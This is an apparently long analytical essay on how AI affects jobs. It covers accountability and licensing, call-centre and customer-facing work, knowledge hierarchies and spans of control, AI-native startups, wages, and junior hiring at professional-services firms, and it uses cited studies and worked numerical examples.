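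An AI system could easily propose a sensible order of work, but Garicano argues that the plumber also has to accept it. People put up with decisions they dislike if the process looks fair and the person deciding will suffer for getting it wrong. A client can sue a manager, and the firm can fire her to show that it has made a fresh start. She also has a reputation to lose among people who will deal with her again. The same applies inside an office when marketing wants more advertising, the engineers want more computing power, and someone has to decide who loses because there isn't enough money for both.

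Garicano accepts that AI could acquire this standing in principle. He thinks it is a long way off, because the institutions that hold people to account, such as company registries, professional licences and courts that can compel testimony, took centuries to build.

The argument that responsibility protects jobs may be too reassuring for most employees, because a company can take responsibility for its software's decisions without naming a person for each one. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), a legal paper, cites US guidance from 2023 under which employers may be liable for hiring tools they buy from vendors. If an AI system rejects applicants unlawfully, they can pursue the employer whether or not a recruiter looked at each file. The argument is strongest where colleagues or clients insist on dealing with a person, or where the law requires one.

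Professional licensing is the clearest legal requirement for human involvement. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) points out that only a licensed physician may prescribe, only a licensed attorney may appear in court, and a licensed engineer must sign off on a bridge, even if a machine did the thinking. Agrawal and colleagues (2019) give the example of Kira Systems, whose software scans contracts and picks out the relevant clauses. Regulation still requires lawyers to make the decisions, which protects their jobs but not those of the paralegals who used to read the contracts.

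Liability also affects how much professionals use AI. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) models doctors who are liable for relying on an AI tool that is less accurate for some patients than for others. As liability rises, doctors at first use the tool less for the patients it serves badly. But beyond a certain point, the developer finds it worthwhile to improve accuracy for those patients, and doctors then use the tool more. Liability may therefore slow automation at first and later speed it up.

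Responsibility for decisions doesn't always come with seniority or good pay. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* describes a "moral crumple zone", in which liability falls on the nearest human operator even though that person had little control over the AI's actions. A junior employee who approves hundreds of AI-written letters a day could be in this position. The firm has a reason to keep someone in that job, but this is hardly the kind of responsibility people mean when they say it protects senior staff.

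### One signature for many machines

A firm can comply with a rule that a person must sign its work while employing far fewer people. Suppose that a licensed engineer has to sign every structural drawing, and that ten engineers each complete four drawings a week, spending nine hours preparing each one and one hour checking it. If AI prepares the drawings and checking still takes an hour, one engineer can check and sign all 40. The firm then needs one engineer instead of ten, unless clients order more drawings. If properly checking each AI-prepared drawing takes four hours, the firm needs four engineers.

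The protection therefore depends mostly on how much checking the signer has to do in practice. A firm under pressure to cut costs will want less checking, while courts, insurers and regulators may press for more.

*What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) reports on a focus group of software architects who agreed that a human must always be accountable. One participant doubted that one person could answer for a very large system, saying that "a single person on a huge system will not be accepted." The participant saw two alternatives. Either the company that supplies the AI pays for any damage, or the firm employs enough staff to properly oversee the system. Only the second preserves many jobs. The group also noted that, with AI, one architect can already manage larger parts of a system than before.

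Changes to licensing rules could strengthen or weaken the protection that responsibility gives a job. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* discusses licences that would make the holder strictly liable for any AI output they sign, which should encourage careful checking. It also discusses certifying an AI-assisted workflow instead of the practitioner. A firm might then need fewer fully qualified people, depending on what the certificate required.

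### How keeping the senior can remove the junior

The engineers in this example all had the same job. Where a senior works with a junior, protecting the senior may leave the junior worse off, as Gans shows in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*. In his model, giving a simple task to an expert is expensive because the expert's wage reflects the hardest thing they do, but anyone else given the task has to reconstruct the work that came before. Firms create junior roles when the expert's time costs more than the reconstruction, and AI can reverse which of the two costs more.

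Suppose a law firm partner's time costs $300 an hour and an associate's costs $50. A piece of research takes ten hours by hand, or one hour with AI. If the associate does it, the partner also spends an hour explaining the case and reviewing the result.

| Who does the research | By hand | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Associate, with an hour of the partner's time | $800 | $350 |
| Partner alone | $3,000 | $300 |

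The partner costs six times as much per hour as the associate, so it would be absurd for the partner to do the research by hand. With AI, however, it's slightly cheaper for the partner to do it than to involve the associate, even though the associate uses AI just as well. A rule that a partner must sign the advice protects the partner's job in both cases, but not the associate's.

The firm would keep using the associate, however, if AI also briefed the associate and halved the partner's time on the handover, because the associate's route would then cost $200. The associate's job depends more on how long the partner spends on the handover than on who is better at research.

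### What has happened in auditing

Auditing is a useful test because a qualified person has to sign each audit, while much of the work underneath is routine. The evidence from before generative AI is mixed. Law and Shen found in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* that audit offices adopting AI added auditor jobs, especially at junior and middle levels. Employment rose by 4.3% on average, according to AI + Fraud, a co-author's website. At the 36 largest US audit firms in the 2010s, however, heavier investment in AI specialists preceded cuts in junior staff, with no significant fall among managers or partners. Both findings may be right, because an office can grow while its firm shrinks.

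More recently, signing audits has not protected every partner's job. In April 2026, KPMG decided to cut 10% of its US audit partners, according to Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Cut 10% of US Audit Partners to Reshape Practice* (2026). The practice had about 1,400 partners and managing directors, so the cut affected at most about 140 people. Its revenue was growing, and over two years it had gained more listed audit clients than its main competitors, so a lack of work is unlikely to be the reason. KPMG said it wanted to fit the size and skills of the team to "the power of our audit platform". But it also had more partners than its peers and had been offering them early retirement for several years, so AI may have been only part of the reason.

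The staff who work under the partner who signs the audit are more at risk from the technology itself. Thomas Mackenzie, KPMG's audit technology chief, expects "next to no human beings" to be doing routine audit testing within two to three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Taking Over Audit Functions. Accounting Needs to Get Ready* (2026). In Britain, City AM's *Big Four slash graduate jobs as AI takes on entry level work* reported that KPMG had cut its graduate intake from 1,399 in 2023 to 942, while Deloitte had cut its intake by 18%, EY by 11% and PwC by 6%.

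PwC's UK head, Marco Amitrano, named weak productivity as the biggest cause of his firm's lower intake, although the headline blamed AI (Fortune, 2025). All four firms still planned to hire at least 1,000 juniors in 2026, according to *Why we still need junior accountants in the age of AI* (2026), published by the British accountancy body ICAEW. The 27 Canadian audit professionals interviewed for the University of Waterloo's *Automation isn’t replacing auditors, it’s rewriting the job description* said juniors now interpret complex data from the start instead of cross-checking numbers. The researchers concluded that firms still needed juniors but expected more of them. That fits Rost and Stephany's finding about complex tasks, although interviews can't show how many juniors a firm will hire.

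Research on licensing covers many more occupations, though not AI. The law lets a licensed worker do an unlicensed worker's job but not the reverse, so a licence should protect its holder when jobs are scarce. *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Job Loss During Recessions?* compared licensed and unlicensed US workers across states with different rules. Licences reduced the rise in their holders' unemployment by 0.82 percentage points in the Covid recession and 1.11 points in the Great Recession. If the law treats AI like an unlicensed worker, licence holders may get similar protection from AI. However, the comparison is limited because AI improves each year, while a recession doesn't make unlicensed workers better substitutes.

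Stricter rules can also shrink an occupation. *How State Occupational Licenses Affect Jobs and Salaries* found that a 10% increase in regulatory restrictions raised hourly wages by 3.3% and lowered employment by 4.4%. People who already have the licence may benefit, but trainees face a smaller profession and have no legal claim to the work that AI is taking over.

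## Are customer-facing roles safer?

Customer contact may offer some protection from AI, because customers often want to talk to a person and machines may be bad at handling someone who is upset, confused or undecided. But AI threatens a worker who resets strangers' passwords much more than one who advises the same family on its savings for 20 years.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues sort US occupations into five groups by the β exposure score. Jobs with a lot of customer contact appear in all five.

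| Exposure to AI | Examples of jobs with a lot of contact |
|---|---|
| Highest fifth | Customer service representatives, receptionists, bank tellers, telemarketers, most wholesale sales representatives |
| Second highest | Personal financial advisers, estate agents, lawyers, hotel desk clerks |
| Middle | Mental health counsellors, nurses, schoolteachers, shop sales staff |
| Second lowest | Waiters, cashiers, childcare workers, flight attendants |
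| Lowest | Home health aides, hairdressers, fitness trainers |

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics also recently put customer service representatives among the 206 occupations most exposed to AI, according to TechInformed. The bureau combined three estimates of what AI could do with two records of what people use it for.

The jobs at the bottom of the table mostly involve physical work, so their low scores are weak evidence about the value of customer contact. Therapists are a better guide. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that family therapists and mental health social workers can work remotely but have fairly low exposure, while tellers and receptionists usually can't work remotely and have fairly high exposure. The content of a conversation therefore seems to matter more than whether it happens in person.

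Relationship work isn't always less exposed. Wholesale sales representatives may look after the same accounts for years, yet most of them are in the same group as call-centre staff. The two jobs may differ in how people use AI for them. In Anthropic's March 2025 usage data, wholesale and manufacturing sales representatives were among the occupations with the highest share of complementary use. In the data from September 2025 to April 2026, customer service representatives were among those with the highest share of automating use. The comparison is rough because the datasets cover different kinds of usage.

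### Young agents have lost out, and older ones mostly haven't

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) describes "substantial employment declines" among early-career customer service workers since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In October 2026, the lab's online dashboard showed that employment had fallen noticeably among agents aged 22 to 25 and 26 to 30, and had grown in every older group. Customer service is one of the few occupations for which the Stanford payroll researchers publish employment trends by age.

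Customer service agents of all ages talk to customers, so contact alone can't have protected the older ones. Older agents may get the harder calls, or employers may have hired fewer beginners. The job typically requires only a high school diploma, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that in occupations with few college graduates, the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI extends to workers up to age 30. A few years' experience may therefore protect people less in those occupations.

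Employment of home health aides, by contrast, has grown fastest among workers aged 22 to 25. Aides also have a lot of contact with people, but much of their work is physical. Being young and inexperienced therefore doesn't put someone at risk in every job.

National figures for customer service are worse than the payroll sample suggests. The number of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8%, in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald, while total US employment rose by 0.8%. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) lists them among the AI-exposed occupations that lost the most jobs, along with certain secretaries and salespeople. The growth among older agents may therefore not hold nationally. The payroll sample includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, and total employment in those firms grew by 6.3% between November 2022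 and June 2026, about twice the national rate.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* projects that the number of customer service representatives will fall by 141,800, or 5.3%, from 2.67 million in 2025 to 2.52 million in 2035. That ten-year loss is only slightly more than the occupation lost in the year to May 2025. Total employment is projected to grow by 3.5% over the same decade.

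AI is unlikely to be the only reason for the decline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* projected a 5% fall in employment from 2022 to 2032, a decade that began before most firms had tried generative AI. It also projected about 373,400 openings a year, all to replace people who change occupation or leave the labour force. With that many people leaving, a call centre can shrink quickly without dismissing anyone.

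Low exposure to AI doesn't guarantee growth either, because machines that don't use language models, such as self-checkouts, can also replace workers. Cashiers are in the second-lowest exposure group, but the Bureau expects them to lose 200,600 jobs by 2035, more than any other occupation.

### Customers who hide or misstate the problem

Calls are hard to sort in advance, partly because customers don't always say what is wrong. Silicon Continent reports that the Chinese customer service firm that Yanhui Wu visited in Hangzhou still needed human agents, in particular to recognise what a customer isn't saying and to avoid the kind of conversation that ends up on social media.

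For example, a customer who asks how to cancel a subscription may be angry about a charge. An experienced agent might hear that in the first few seconds. An AI system that correctly explained how to cancel but didn't address the charge would lose the customer.

Handing a call from AI to an agent takes extra time, and how much this protects agents' jobs depends on how many calls are difficult. Suppose a support centre gets 100 calls. Eighty are routine and take an agent 6 minutes each, and 20 are difficult and take 12 minutes each, so agents spend 720 minutes on the phone. Nobody can tell the calls apart at the start, so the firm has AI answer all of them and pass on the difficult ones. Each of those now takes an agent 16 minutes, because the agent has to find out what has happened and calm the customer down, so agents spend 320 minutes on the phone in total.

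| Delicate calls out of 100 | Agents' time without AI | Agents' time when AI answers first |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 720 minutes | 320 minutes |
| 50 | 900 minutes | 800 minutes |
| 60 | 960 minutes | 960 minutes |

With 20 delicate calls, the firm needs fewer than half its agents, even though every handover is slow and annoying. The saving nearly disappears only when more than half the calls are delicate. A parcel company probably gets mostly routine calls, while a hospital's complaints office may get hardly any routine ones. So AI can be bad at difficult conversations and still displace most of the people in a call centre. Wu's firm may well need human agents for years, but not necessarily as many as before.

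The calls that remain are also more delicate. Beginners used to learn the job by taking calls about password resets and late deliveries, and a firm that has automated those calls may prefer to keep agents who already know how to handle an angry customer. That would fit the age pattern in the payroll data, although the data don't record which calls each agent takes.

Firms can use AI to help customer-service agents rather than to answer calls itself. At one large call centre, an AI assistant increased agents' productivity by 15%, according to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). Customers still speak to a person under this arrangement, but the call centre may need fewer agents.

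### Trust built over repeated dealings

Someone who phones a call centre rarely gets the same agent twice, but a factory manager who has bought from the same sales representative for ten years knows how the representative behaved the last time a delivery went wrong.

Silicon Continent draws on two economists to explain why this matters. Kenneth Arrow argued that trust saves a lot of trouble in business but that nobody can simply buy it. Trusting someone in this sense means expecting that they would lose their reputation if they cheated you, and that they'll still be around tomorrow to suffer the loss. Oliver Williamson added that trust matters most once one side has made an investment it can't take elsewhere. Elon Musk's company xAI could have built its Colossus data centre in a city other than Memphis, but after it had sunk billions of dollars into the site, the city was able to demand concessions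 and did so.

Buyers in that position want to deal with someone who has something to lose, like the site manager in Garicano's example. The argument is convincing for a large negotiation but weaker where customers trust the company more than the person. Many people who have used the same bank for decades couldn't name anyone who works there. If the bank's name reassures them more than its staff do, the bank loses little by serving them with software.

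Customer contact also becomes more valuable when AI takes over other tasks in a broad job. In Imas's example, a management consultant who no longer does the first pass of the data analysis and slides can spend more time with the client, making them comfortable with a plan and getting their departments to agree to it. But for a support agent, the conversation is the task the firm is trying to automate. The consultant's advantage therefore comes partly from having other tasks that AI can take over, and a junior consultant who never meets the client doesn't have that advantage.

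### Do people pay more for a human?

Customers might also prefer a person even if a machine did the work equally well. Imas thinks this preference will support a lot of employment. As AI makes goods cheaper, he expects people to spend the savings where human involvement is part of what they are buying. Similarly, agriculture's share of American workers fell from 40% in 1900 to under 2% now, because farms became more productive and richer households spent a smaller share of their income on food. Imas's list of durable jobs includes nurses, therapists, teachers, personal chefs, live performers and childcare workers.

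The experiments behind this idea are about owning goods rather than being served. In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2024) found that people would pay more for a good as the experimenters barred more people from getting it. In auctions, randomly excluding some people made the remaining bidders bid substantially more. Chicago Booth, the business school where Imas works, puts the premium for exclusive goods at 50% or more. In a separate study with Graelin Mandel, described in Silicon Continent, Imas found that this premium fell by half when a machine had made the good.

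If exclusivity adds $50 to the price of a $100 handmade print, it would add about $25 to a machine-made one. People in the study cared who made the print, but exclusivity still added a premium to the machine-made version. This is hard to apply to a phone call about a blocked bank card, because nobody values that call for being exclusive.

Research on art points the same way and has the same limitation. East Carolina University's *Research reveals consumers value human-created art over AI art* (2026) describes a study that found the preference stated in the title. In experiments reported in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people valued work more when its label named a human maker and less when it was labelled as AI art, even if AI had only helped a human artist. If clients feel the same about advice, a financial adviser who lets AI draft her recommendations could lose some of the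 premium for human advice. But the effect may be much smaller for advice, because a mortgage recommendation doesn't express something about its maker as a painting does.

Customers' preference for people also has to bring in enough money to cover the extra cost of human staff. Suppose a call costs a company $8 with a human agent and $1 with AI. Keeping the agent is worthwhile only if the agent brings in at least $7 more per call, through higher prices or by keeping customers who would otherwise leave. A therapist's clients pay for the conversation, so their preference for a person directly affects what she can charge. Someone calling about a blocked card has already chosen the bank, and may stay even if they would have liked to speak to a person.

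The official projections only partly support Imas's list. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of childcare workers to fall by 2% by 2035, even though few parents would let a machine look after their toddler. Where customers want a person, the number of jobs still depends on how many people need the service and can pay for it.

### Tellers, advisers and their trainees

Bank tellers meet customers all day, but most of those customers want something simple and don't mind who does it. The Bureau expects teller jobs to fall by 13.2% by 2035. A bank's financial adviser, by contrast, may spend an hour finding out that a couple who asked about pensions disagree about whether to sell the house. They tell her because they have known her for years, and they would notice if someone else took her place. Advisers are fairly exposed to AI, but they aren't among the 30 occupations with the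 largest projected losses.

Client contact protects an established bank adviser because her clients have needs that are hard to predict, come back to her in particular, and would pay to keep her. Most of that protection takes years to build. A trainee adviser has no clients of his own and may spend his first years preparing documents for meetings that someone else runs. His job then depends on whether the bank still wants to pay for that preparation. A new home health aide has a safer start because her patients need her help from the first day.

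## What happens to an organisation's pyramid when AI can do the work at its base?

A financial adviser with a few trainees under her is a small pyramid. The trainees do the routine work so that she can spend her time on work only she knows how to do. Law firms, audit practices and consultancies have the same shape on a larger scale. If AI can do the trainees' work, the effect on the pyramid depends on how good the AI is and how firms use it. The base may shrink while the top stays, as one would expect, but firms may instead have more reason to cut the middle, and a base that shrinks at first may grow back.

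### How many juniors can one expert support?

In 2000 Luis Garicano, who helped develop the theory of weak and strong bundles, published a model of what economists now call a knowledge hierarchy. In it, workers attempt every problem first and pass the ones they can't solve up to an expert. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg explain in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (2014) that teaching everyone everything would be very expensive, so most people learn the routine part of the work and ask how to do the rest.

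Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, use a version with two layers. Each worker takes on one problem per period and can solve a share z of them. Each request for help takes up a share h of the expert's period, whether or not she knows the answer. One worker therefore uses h × (1 − z) of her time, and the number of workers she can support, her span of control, is:

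n = 1/(h × (1 − z))

Suppose the period is a week, workers solve 80% of problems by themselves, and each request takes a quarter of the expert's week. Twenty workers then send up four requests a week, which fills her time exactly. If she can solve 95% of all problems, the team completes 19 a week on average. Without her, the workers would complete 16.

| Share of problems workers solve | Workers per expert if a request takes a quarter of a week | Workers per expert if it takes an eighth |
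|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 20 |
| 80% | 20 | 40 |
| 90% | 40 | 80 |

The number of workers one expert can support depends heavily on the share of problems those workers can solve themselves. When workers go from solving 80% of problems to solving 90%, they ask half as many questions, so the expert can support twice as many of them. The theory also predicts that more knowledgeable managers lead larger teams, and Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg cite a study of US law firms that found this.

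If 20 AI agents that also solve 80% of problems replace the 20 workers, the expert still gets four requests a week and the team still completes 19 problems, but the firm employs one person instead of 21.

The expert's pay depends on what the agents cost. Ide and Talamàs assume there is so much computing power that some agents have to work unsupervised, so renting an agent costs only what it could produce by itself. If a solved problem is worth $1,000, the agents cost $16,000 a week and bring in $19,000, which leaves the expert $3,000, compared with the $950 she would make working alone. Human workers of the same ability would have cost her more, because in the model experts compete to hire them.

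### Who gains when AI joins the hierarchy?

Ide and Talamàs model a whole economy of such firms. Their results depend on whether AI knows as much as a worker or as much as an expert, and on whether it can work by itself.

| Type of AI | Where people move | Who gains most | Who tends to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, at workers' level | From routine work into expert roles | The most knowledgeable | People with about as much knowledge as AI, and often those with the least |
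| Autonomous, at experts' level | From expert roles into routine work | The most and the least knowledgeable | People in the middle |
| Assistant only | Depends on how much AI knows | The least knowledgeable | Some of the people above them |

Autonomous AI that performs at workers' level makes routine work cheap, which raises demand for people who can handle the exceptions. The most capable workers therefore become experts. But the best experts now spend their time supervising AI, so the remaining workers have to take their questions to less knowledgeable experts than before, and they solve fewer problems. The least knowledgeable workers end up worse off unless AI is good enough for their larger share of the firm's output to make up for the worse advice.

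When AI is as good as an expert, it makes advice cheap instead. The least capable experts can no longer earn a living by answering questions, so they go back to routine work. Beginners gain from the cheap advice, and the top experts gain from having very capable AI workers.

An AI assistant that can only give advice doesn't compete with workers for routine tasks. Its advice is also nearly free in the model, because the computing power has no other use. The least knowledgeable workers therefore do better than with autonomous AI or no AI. The most knowledgeable prefer autonomous AI, and total output is higher with it, so a government that restricted AI to giving advice would reduce inequality but also lower output.

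The same AI system can count as a worker in one country and an expert in another, because it takes more knowledge to become an expert where people know more and communication is better. A system that pushes people up into problem-solving in a rich economy might push them down into routine work in a poorer one.

### Unemployment, uneven abilities and mistakes

In this model, anyone whom AI displaces finds other work, because Ide and Talamàs assume that there is always more work than people and AI together can do. In an extension where computing power exceeds the available work, everyone who knows less than AI becomes unemployed, and those who know more keep jobs solving the problems it can't. A law firm with a fixed list of clients looks more like the extension, because if AI replaces its 20 associates, the firm has no reason to make them all partners.

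The model also ranks all knowledge on one scale, so an expert can solve every problem a worker can, and more. I expect this assumption to matter most in practice, since AI may know more case law than any partner and still misjudge a client.

In *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026), AI is better than people at one kind of knowledge and worse at another, and this can reverse the effect of progress on wages.

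Suppose AI attempts 100 problems, solves 60 and passes the other 40 to a person, who can solve 20 of them. AI then improves and solves 20 of those 40 itself. If the person could have solved only five of the 20 that AI now solves, the person receives the remaining 20 and can solve 15. The person's success rate has risen from 50% to 75%, so an hour of human time is worth more, even though fewer problems need a person. If the person could have solved all 20 that AI now solves, however, neither could solve the remaining 20, and human time would be worth less. The gain therefore depends on AI taking over problems that used to waste people's time. It also depends on having enough extra work to keep people busy, since each person now supports twice as many machines.

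AI also often fails to detect its own errors, whereas in the 20-agent example the agents pass up exactly the problems they can't solve. If the expert also had to check their answers to the other 80% of problems, at a tenth of a week each, she could supervise about eight agents instead of 20.

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) builds this checking of AI's answers into a model of a knowledge hierarchy. In the model, when AI does juniors' tasks, firms hire fewer juniors but want them to know more, because people can only check answers in areas they understand. When AI assists juniors instead, firms can hire people who know less. Using AI to do or speed up the experts' work also reduces how much juniors need to know.

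In every version of the model, the number of workers per expert first falls and then rises as AI improves. Demand for senior people may therefore hold up or even grow for a while before it drops. The model does not specify when the turning point comes, so a few years of stable senior employment would be consistent with it and would not show that senior jobs are safe in the long run.

### A pyramid that narrows may widen again

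The base of the pyramid also supplies the next generation of seniors. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, show that this ties the long-run shape of a firm to how quickly people move through it:

juniors per senior = share of seniors who leave ÷ (chance that a junior qualifies × share of juniors who stay)

If 10% of seniors and 30% of juniors leave each year, and a junior has a 5% chance of qualifying for a senior post, the firm needs about 2.9 juniors per senior. This ratio doesn't depend on productivity, so AI that only makes people faster leaves the firm's long-run shape unchanged. It can still change the shape in the short run. Suppose a senior does twice as much work as a junior, AI makes both 20% more productive, and the amount of work stays the same.

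| | Seniors | Juniors | Juniors per senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 286 | 2.9 |
| First year with AI | 100 | 205 | 2.0 |
| Long run | 83 | 238 | 2.9 |

The firm keeps its seniors in the first year, so only the number of juniors falls, by 28%. As seniors leave, the firm hires more juniors again to replace them, though never as many as before. If the productivity gap between seniors and juniors is larger, firms can alternate between having too many seniors and too few. People who start their careers during a hiring freeze lose out, while those who start a few years later benefit from the shortage.

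The pyramid changes shape permanently only if juniors learn faster. If AI tripled a junior's chance of qualifying to 15%, the firm would need slightly fewer juniors than seniors. Consultants call a firm with most of its staff in the middle a diamond, and PwC's chief AI officer has predicted that firms will move towards that shape. A fall in junior hiring over two or three years isn't enough to show whether the change is permanent or firms have only frozen hiring temporarily.

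### Startups that build their business around AI

New firms are a useful test because they have no pyramid to protect. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compares startups that build their business around AI with other startups of the same age and industry. The sample includes firms from Y Combinator, an American startup programme, and US firms that first raised venture capital between 2020 and 2024.

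The AI-native firms were 25% smaller and their hierarchies were half a seniority level flatter, yet investors valued them about as highly. Engineers made up a 13% larger share of their staff. *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors, Harvard finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares of entry-level workers and managers were each about 15% lower, while the share of senior workers was 20% higher. The article's summary describes the 15% as lower entry-level hiring, but the figure refers to entry-level workers' share of staff.

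HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports that the entry-level share was about four percentage points lower at AI-native startups, which implies roughly 23% of staff instead of 27%. An ordinary startup with 20 people would have about five entry-level employees, and a comparable AI-native one with 15 people would have three or four. The smaller headcount accounts for more of that gap than the lower entry-level share does.

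It's less clear that these firms are small because AI does their juniors' work. Kim and Koning distinguish between staff using AI tools and firms building AI into what they sell. Job advertisements from AI-native firms mentioned tools such as Cursor, an AI program for writing code, 2.6 times as often as those from other startups. But these mentions didn't predict a smaller workforce, while building AI into the product did. FazeShift, for example, whose software sends invoices and collects payments, has a team of ten. A conventional provider would need many more people to deliver the same service. So an established firm that gives its staff chatbots may not end up with the same shape. The comparison is also only a correlation, and founders who choose AI products may prefer small, senior teams anyway.

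Older startups give better evidence of cause, because researchers can compare them before and after ChatGPT. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) followed 94,789 US startups founded between 2018 and 2021. Employment fell by 8% in startups whose tasks were all exposed to AI, relative to those with no exposure. The fall was mainly among juniors and people who carried out plans that others had made. The average startup had 31% exposure, which implies a fall of about 2.5%. Most of the fall came from people leaving rather than reduced hiring. About half of those who left took around six months longer to find work, and many ended up in jobs that paid less.

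Markets with more exposure to AI gained 6% more startups, which made up for the lost jobs and left total startup employment almost unchanged, although managers and senior staff made up a slightly larger share of it. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) found a larger increase in startup formation, of 20% in more exposed industries, and a net gain in jobs. Smaller firms don't have to mean fewer jobs if there are more firms, but beginners may still find that more of those jobs require experience.

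### Are wages changing as the model predicts?

Under the theory, wages should also fall at the bottom of the hierarchy and rise at the top if AI competes with workers and helps experts. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2025), in *AI Is Already Eroding Wages*, compared US firms by how exposed their jobs were to AI before ChatGPT appeared. Starting pay in exposed firms fell by 6.3% for juniors and 5.9% for mid-level staff, relative to the least exposed firms, while senior pay held steady or rose. The junior share of new positions fell by 4% in 2024, and the mid-level share grew by about the same amount.

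Azar and colleagues see this as support for Ide and Talamàs's account of autonomous AI that performs at workers' level, in which displaced workers move up and compete for the jobs above them. That would explain why mid-level pay fell even though firms were filling more mid-level posts. But new junior and mid-level recruits in exposed firms also had less education than before, which may account for some of the fall in pay. Many of the salaries are also estimates from a statistical model, and the study measures firms' exposure to AI rather than whether they used it.

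### Junior intake in professional services

Accounting and consulting firms are the classic pyramids, and they are cutting junior recruitment outside Britain too. In the United States, PwC's chief executive said the firm was hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*).

However, *PwC chief* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reported in October that PwC's UK chief executive expects junior hiring across professional services to "push back up". If he is right, the recent cuts may be closer to the temporary freeze in Friebel's model than to a permanent diamond shape. The cuts may also have had little to do with AI. *The Big Four must wake up from their pandemic dream* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) argues that a surge of work during the pandemic gave these firms false hope of double-digit growth. A firm that had hired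 for such growth would cut its intake when the growth didn't come, even without AI.

Intake figures also don't show the shape of the pyramid, which depends on the number of juniors per partner. Suppose an audit practice has ten juniors per partner and cuts its intake by a third, as KPMG did in Britain. Once the smaller intakes have replaced the larger ones, it has 6.7 juniors per partner. If it also cuts a tenth of its partners, as KPMG decided to do in its US audit practice, it has 7.4. The pyramid narrows in both cases, but less if the practice cuts partners too.

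KPMG has also cut existing staff in Britain. The Irish Times' *KPMG UK to cut another 200 jobs, including roles working on AI* (2026) reported the cuts in September, six months after the firm put close to 600 jobs at risk.

The available evidence from law and banking is more about what juniors do than how many there are. Ide and Talamàs cite a 2022 survey in which lawyers who handle mergers said that automated document review had let juniors spend more time on clients and legal analysis. They also cite Beane and Anthony's research on investment banks, which found that junior analysts were becoming more distant from senior partners as AI took over tasks they used to share. Both findings fit the model's prediction that, with AI at workers' level, some juniors move up and others get less of the best experts' attention. But neither the survey nor the case study shows how common either outcome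 is.

### When the middle shrinks instead

The span formula also explains why a firm might cut managers and keep its workers. Suppose a company has 400 workers who solve 80% of their problems, and 20 team leaders who each support 20 workers. An AI assistant then helps the workers solve 90%. Each team leader can now support 40 workers, so the company needs only ten team leaders. It still needs all 400 workers, because each still takes on one problem a week.

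AI could have the same effect by making each request quicker to handle. In *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026), AI makes people easier to coordinate, so each manager can run a larger team and hierarchies get flatter. The pay gap between the remaining managers and their workers also widens.

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* by comparing the cost of a person with the cost of AI at each level, including the cost of mistakes. If replacing people saves more money at higher levels but is also harder there, middle managers can be the most exposed, because a firm can save a fair amount by replacing them without much difficulty. This result holds only under particular conditions, and the model leaves out how workers pass difficult problems up to managers, which is the main reason for having managers in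 a knowledge hierarchy.

Some real firms show signs of this. The AI-native startups had as large a shortfall in managers as in beginners. Among established companies, Air Canada laid off middle managers as part of a plan to streamline the business with digital and AI tools, according to HCAMag. Gupta's startups, however, ended up with a slightly larger share of managers and senior staff, so firms aren't all cutting the same layer.

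Companies were also removing layers of management long before generative AI. *The Flattening Firm*, Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf's paper on this trend, appeared in 2006. Email and other cheap communication had already made it easier for one manager to support more people, so a company that cuts managers today may be continuing an old trend.

A manager's risk of being displaced by AI depends on what his team needs from him. If his workers mostly ask him questions that an AI assistant can answer, the company may need fewer managers like him, even if he has 15 years' experience. If they bring him disputes between departments or customers threatening to leave, a better assistant gives him more time for those.

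## If AI helps beginners most, why might firms hire fewer of them?

In early experiments with generative AI, the least skilled or least experienced people usually gained the most, which seems like a reason for firms to hire more beginners. Yet several labour market studies link AI to falling junior employment. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) argue in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* that both findings can be right, because making beginners better at a task can also reduce the number of beginners a firm needs.

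### The early experiments

The best-studied case is a call centre where an AI assistant raised agents' productivity by 15%. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,172 customer support agents at a company that sells business software. The assistant suggested replies during text chats, and agents could use, edit or ignore them. Managers gave it to different agents at different times, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents still waiting for it. A small randomised pilot gave similar results.

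Customer service agents in the least skilled fifth solved 36% more problems per hour with the AI assistant. The most skilled fifth solved no more than before, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Among equally skilled agents, those in their first month solved about 0.7 more problems an hour with AI, while those with more than a year in the job saw no gain. Without AI, new agents started at about 1.8 problems an hour and took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. With it, new agents reached that rate in two months. At Alibaba, too, AI may have disrupted the way the best agents work, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026).

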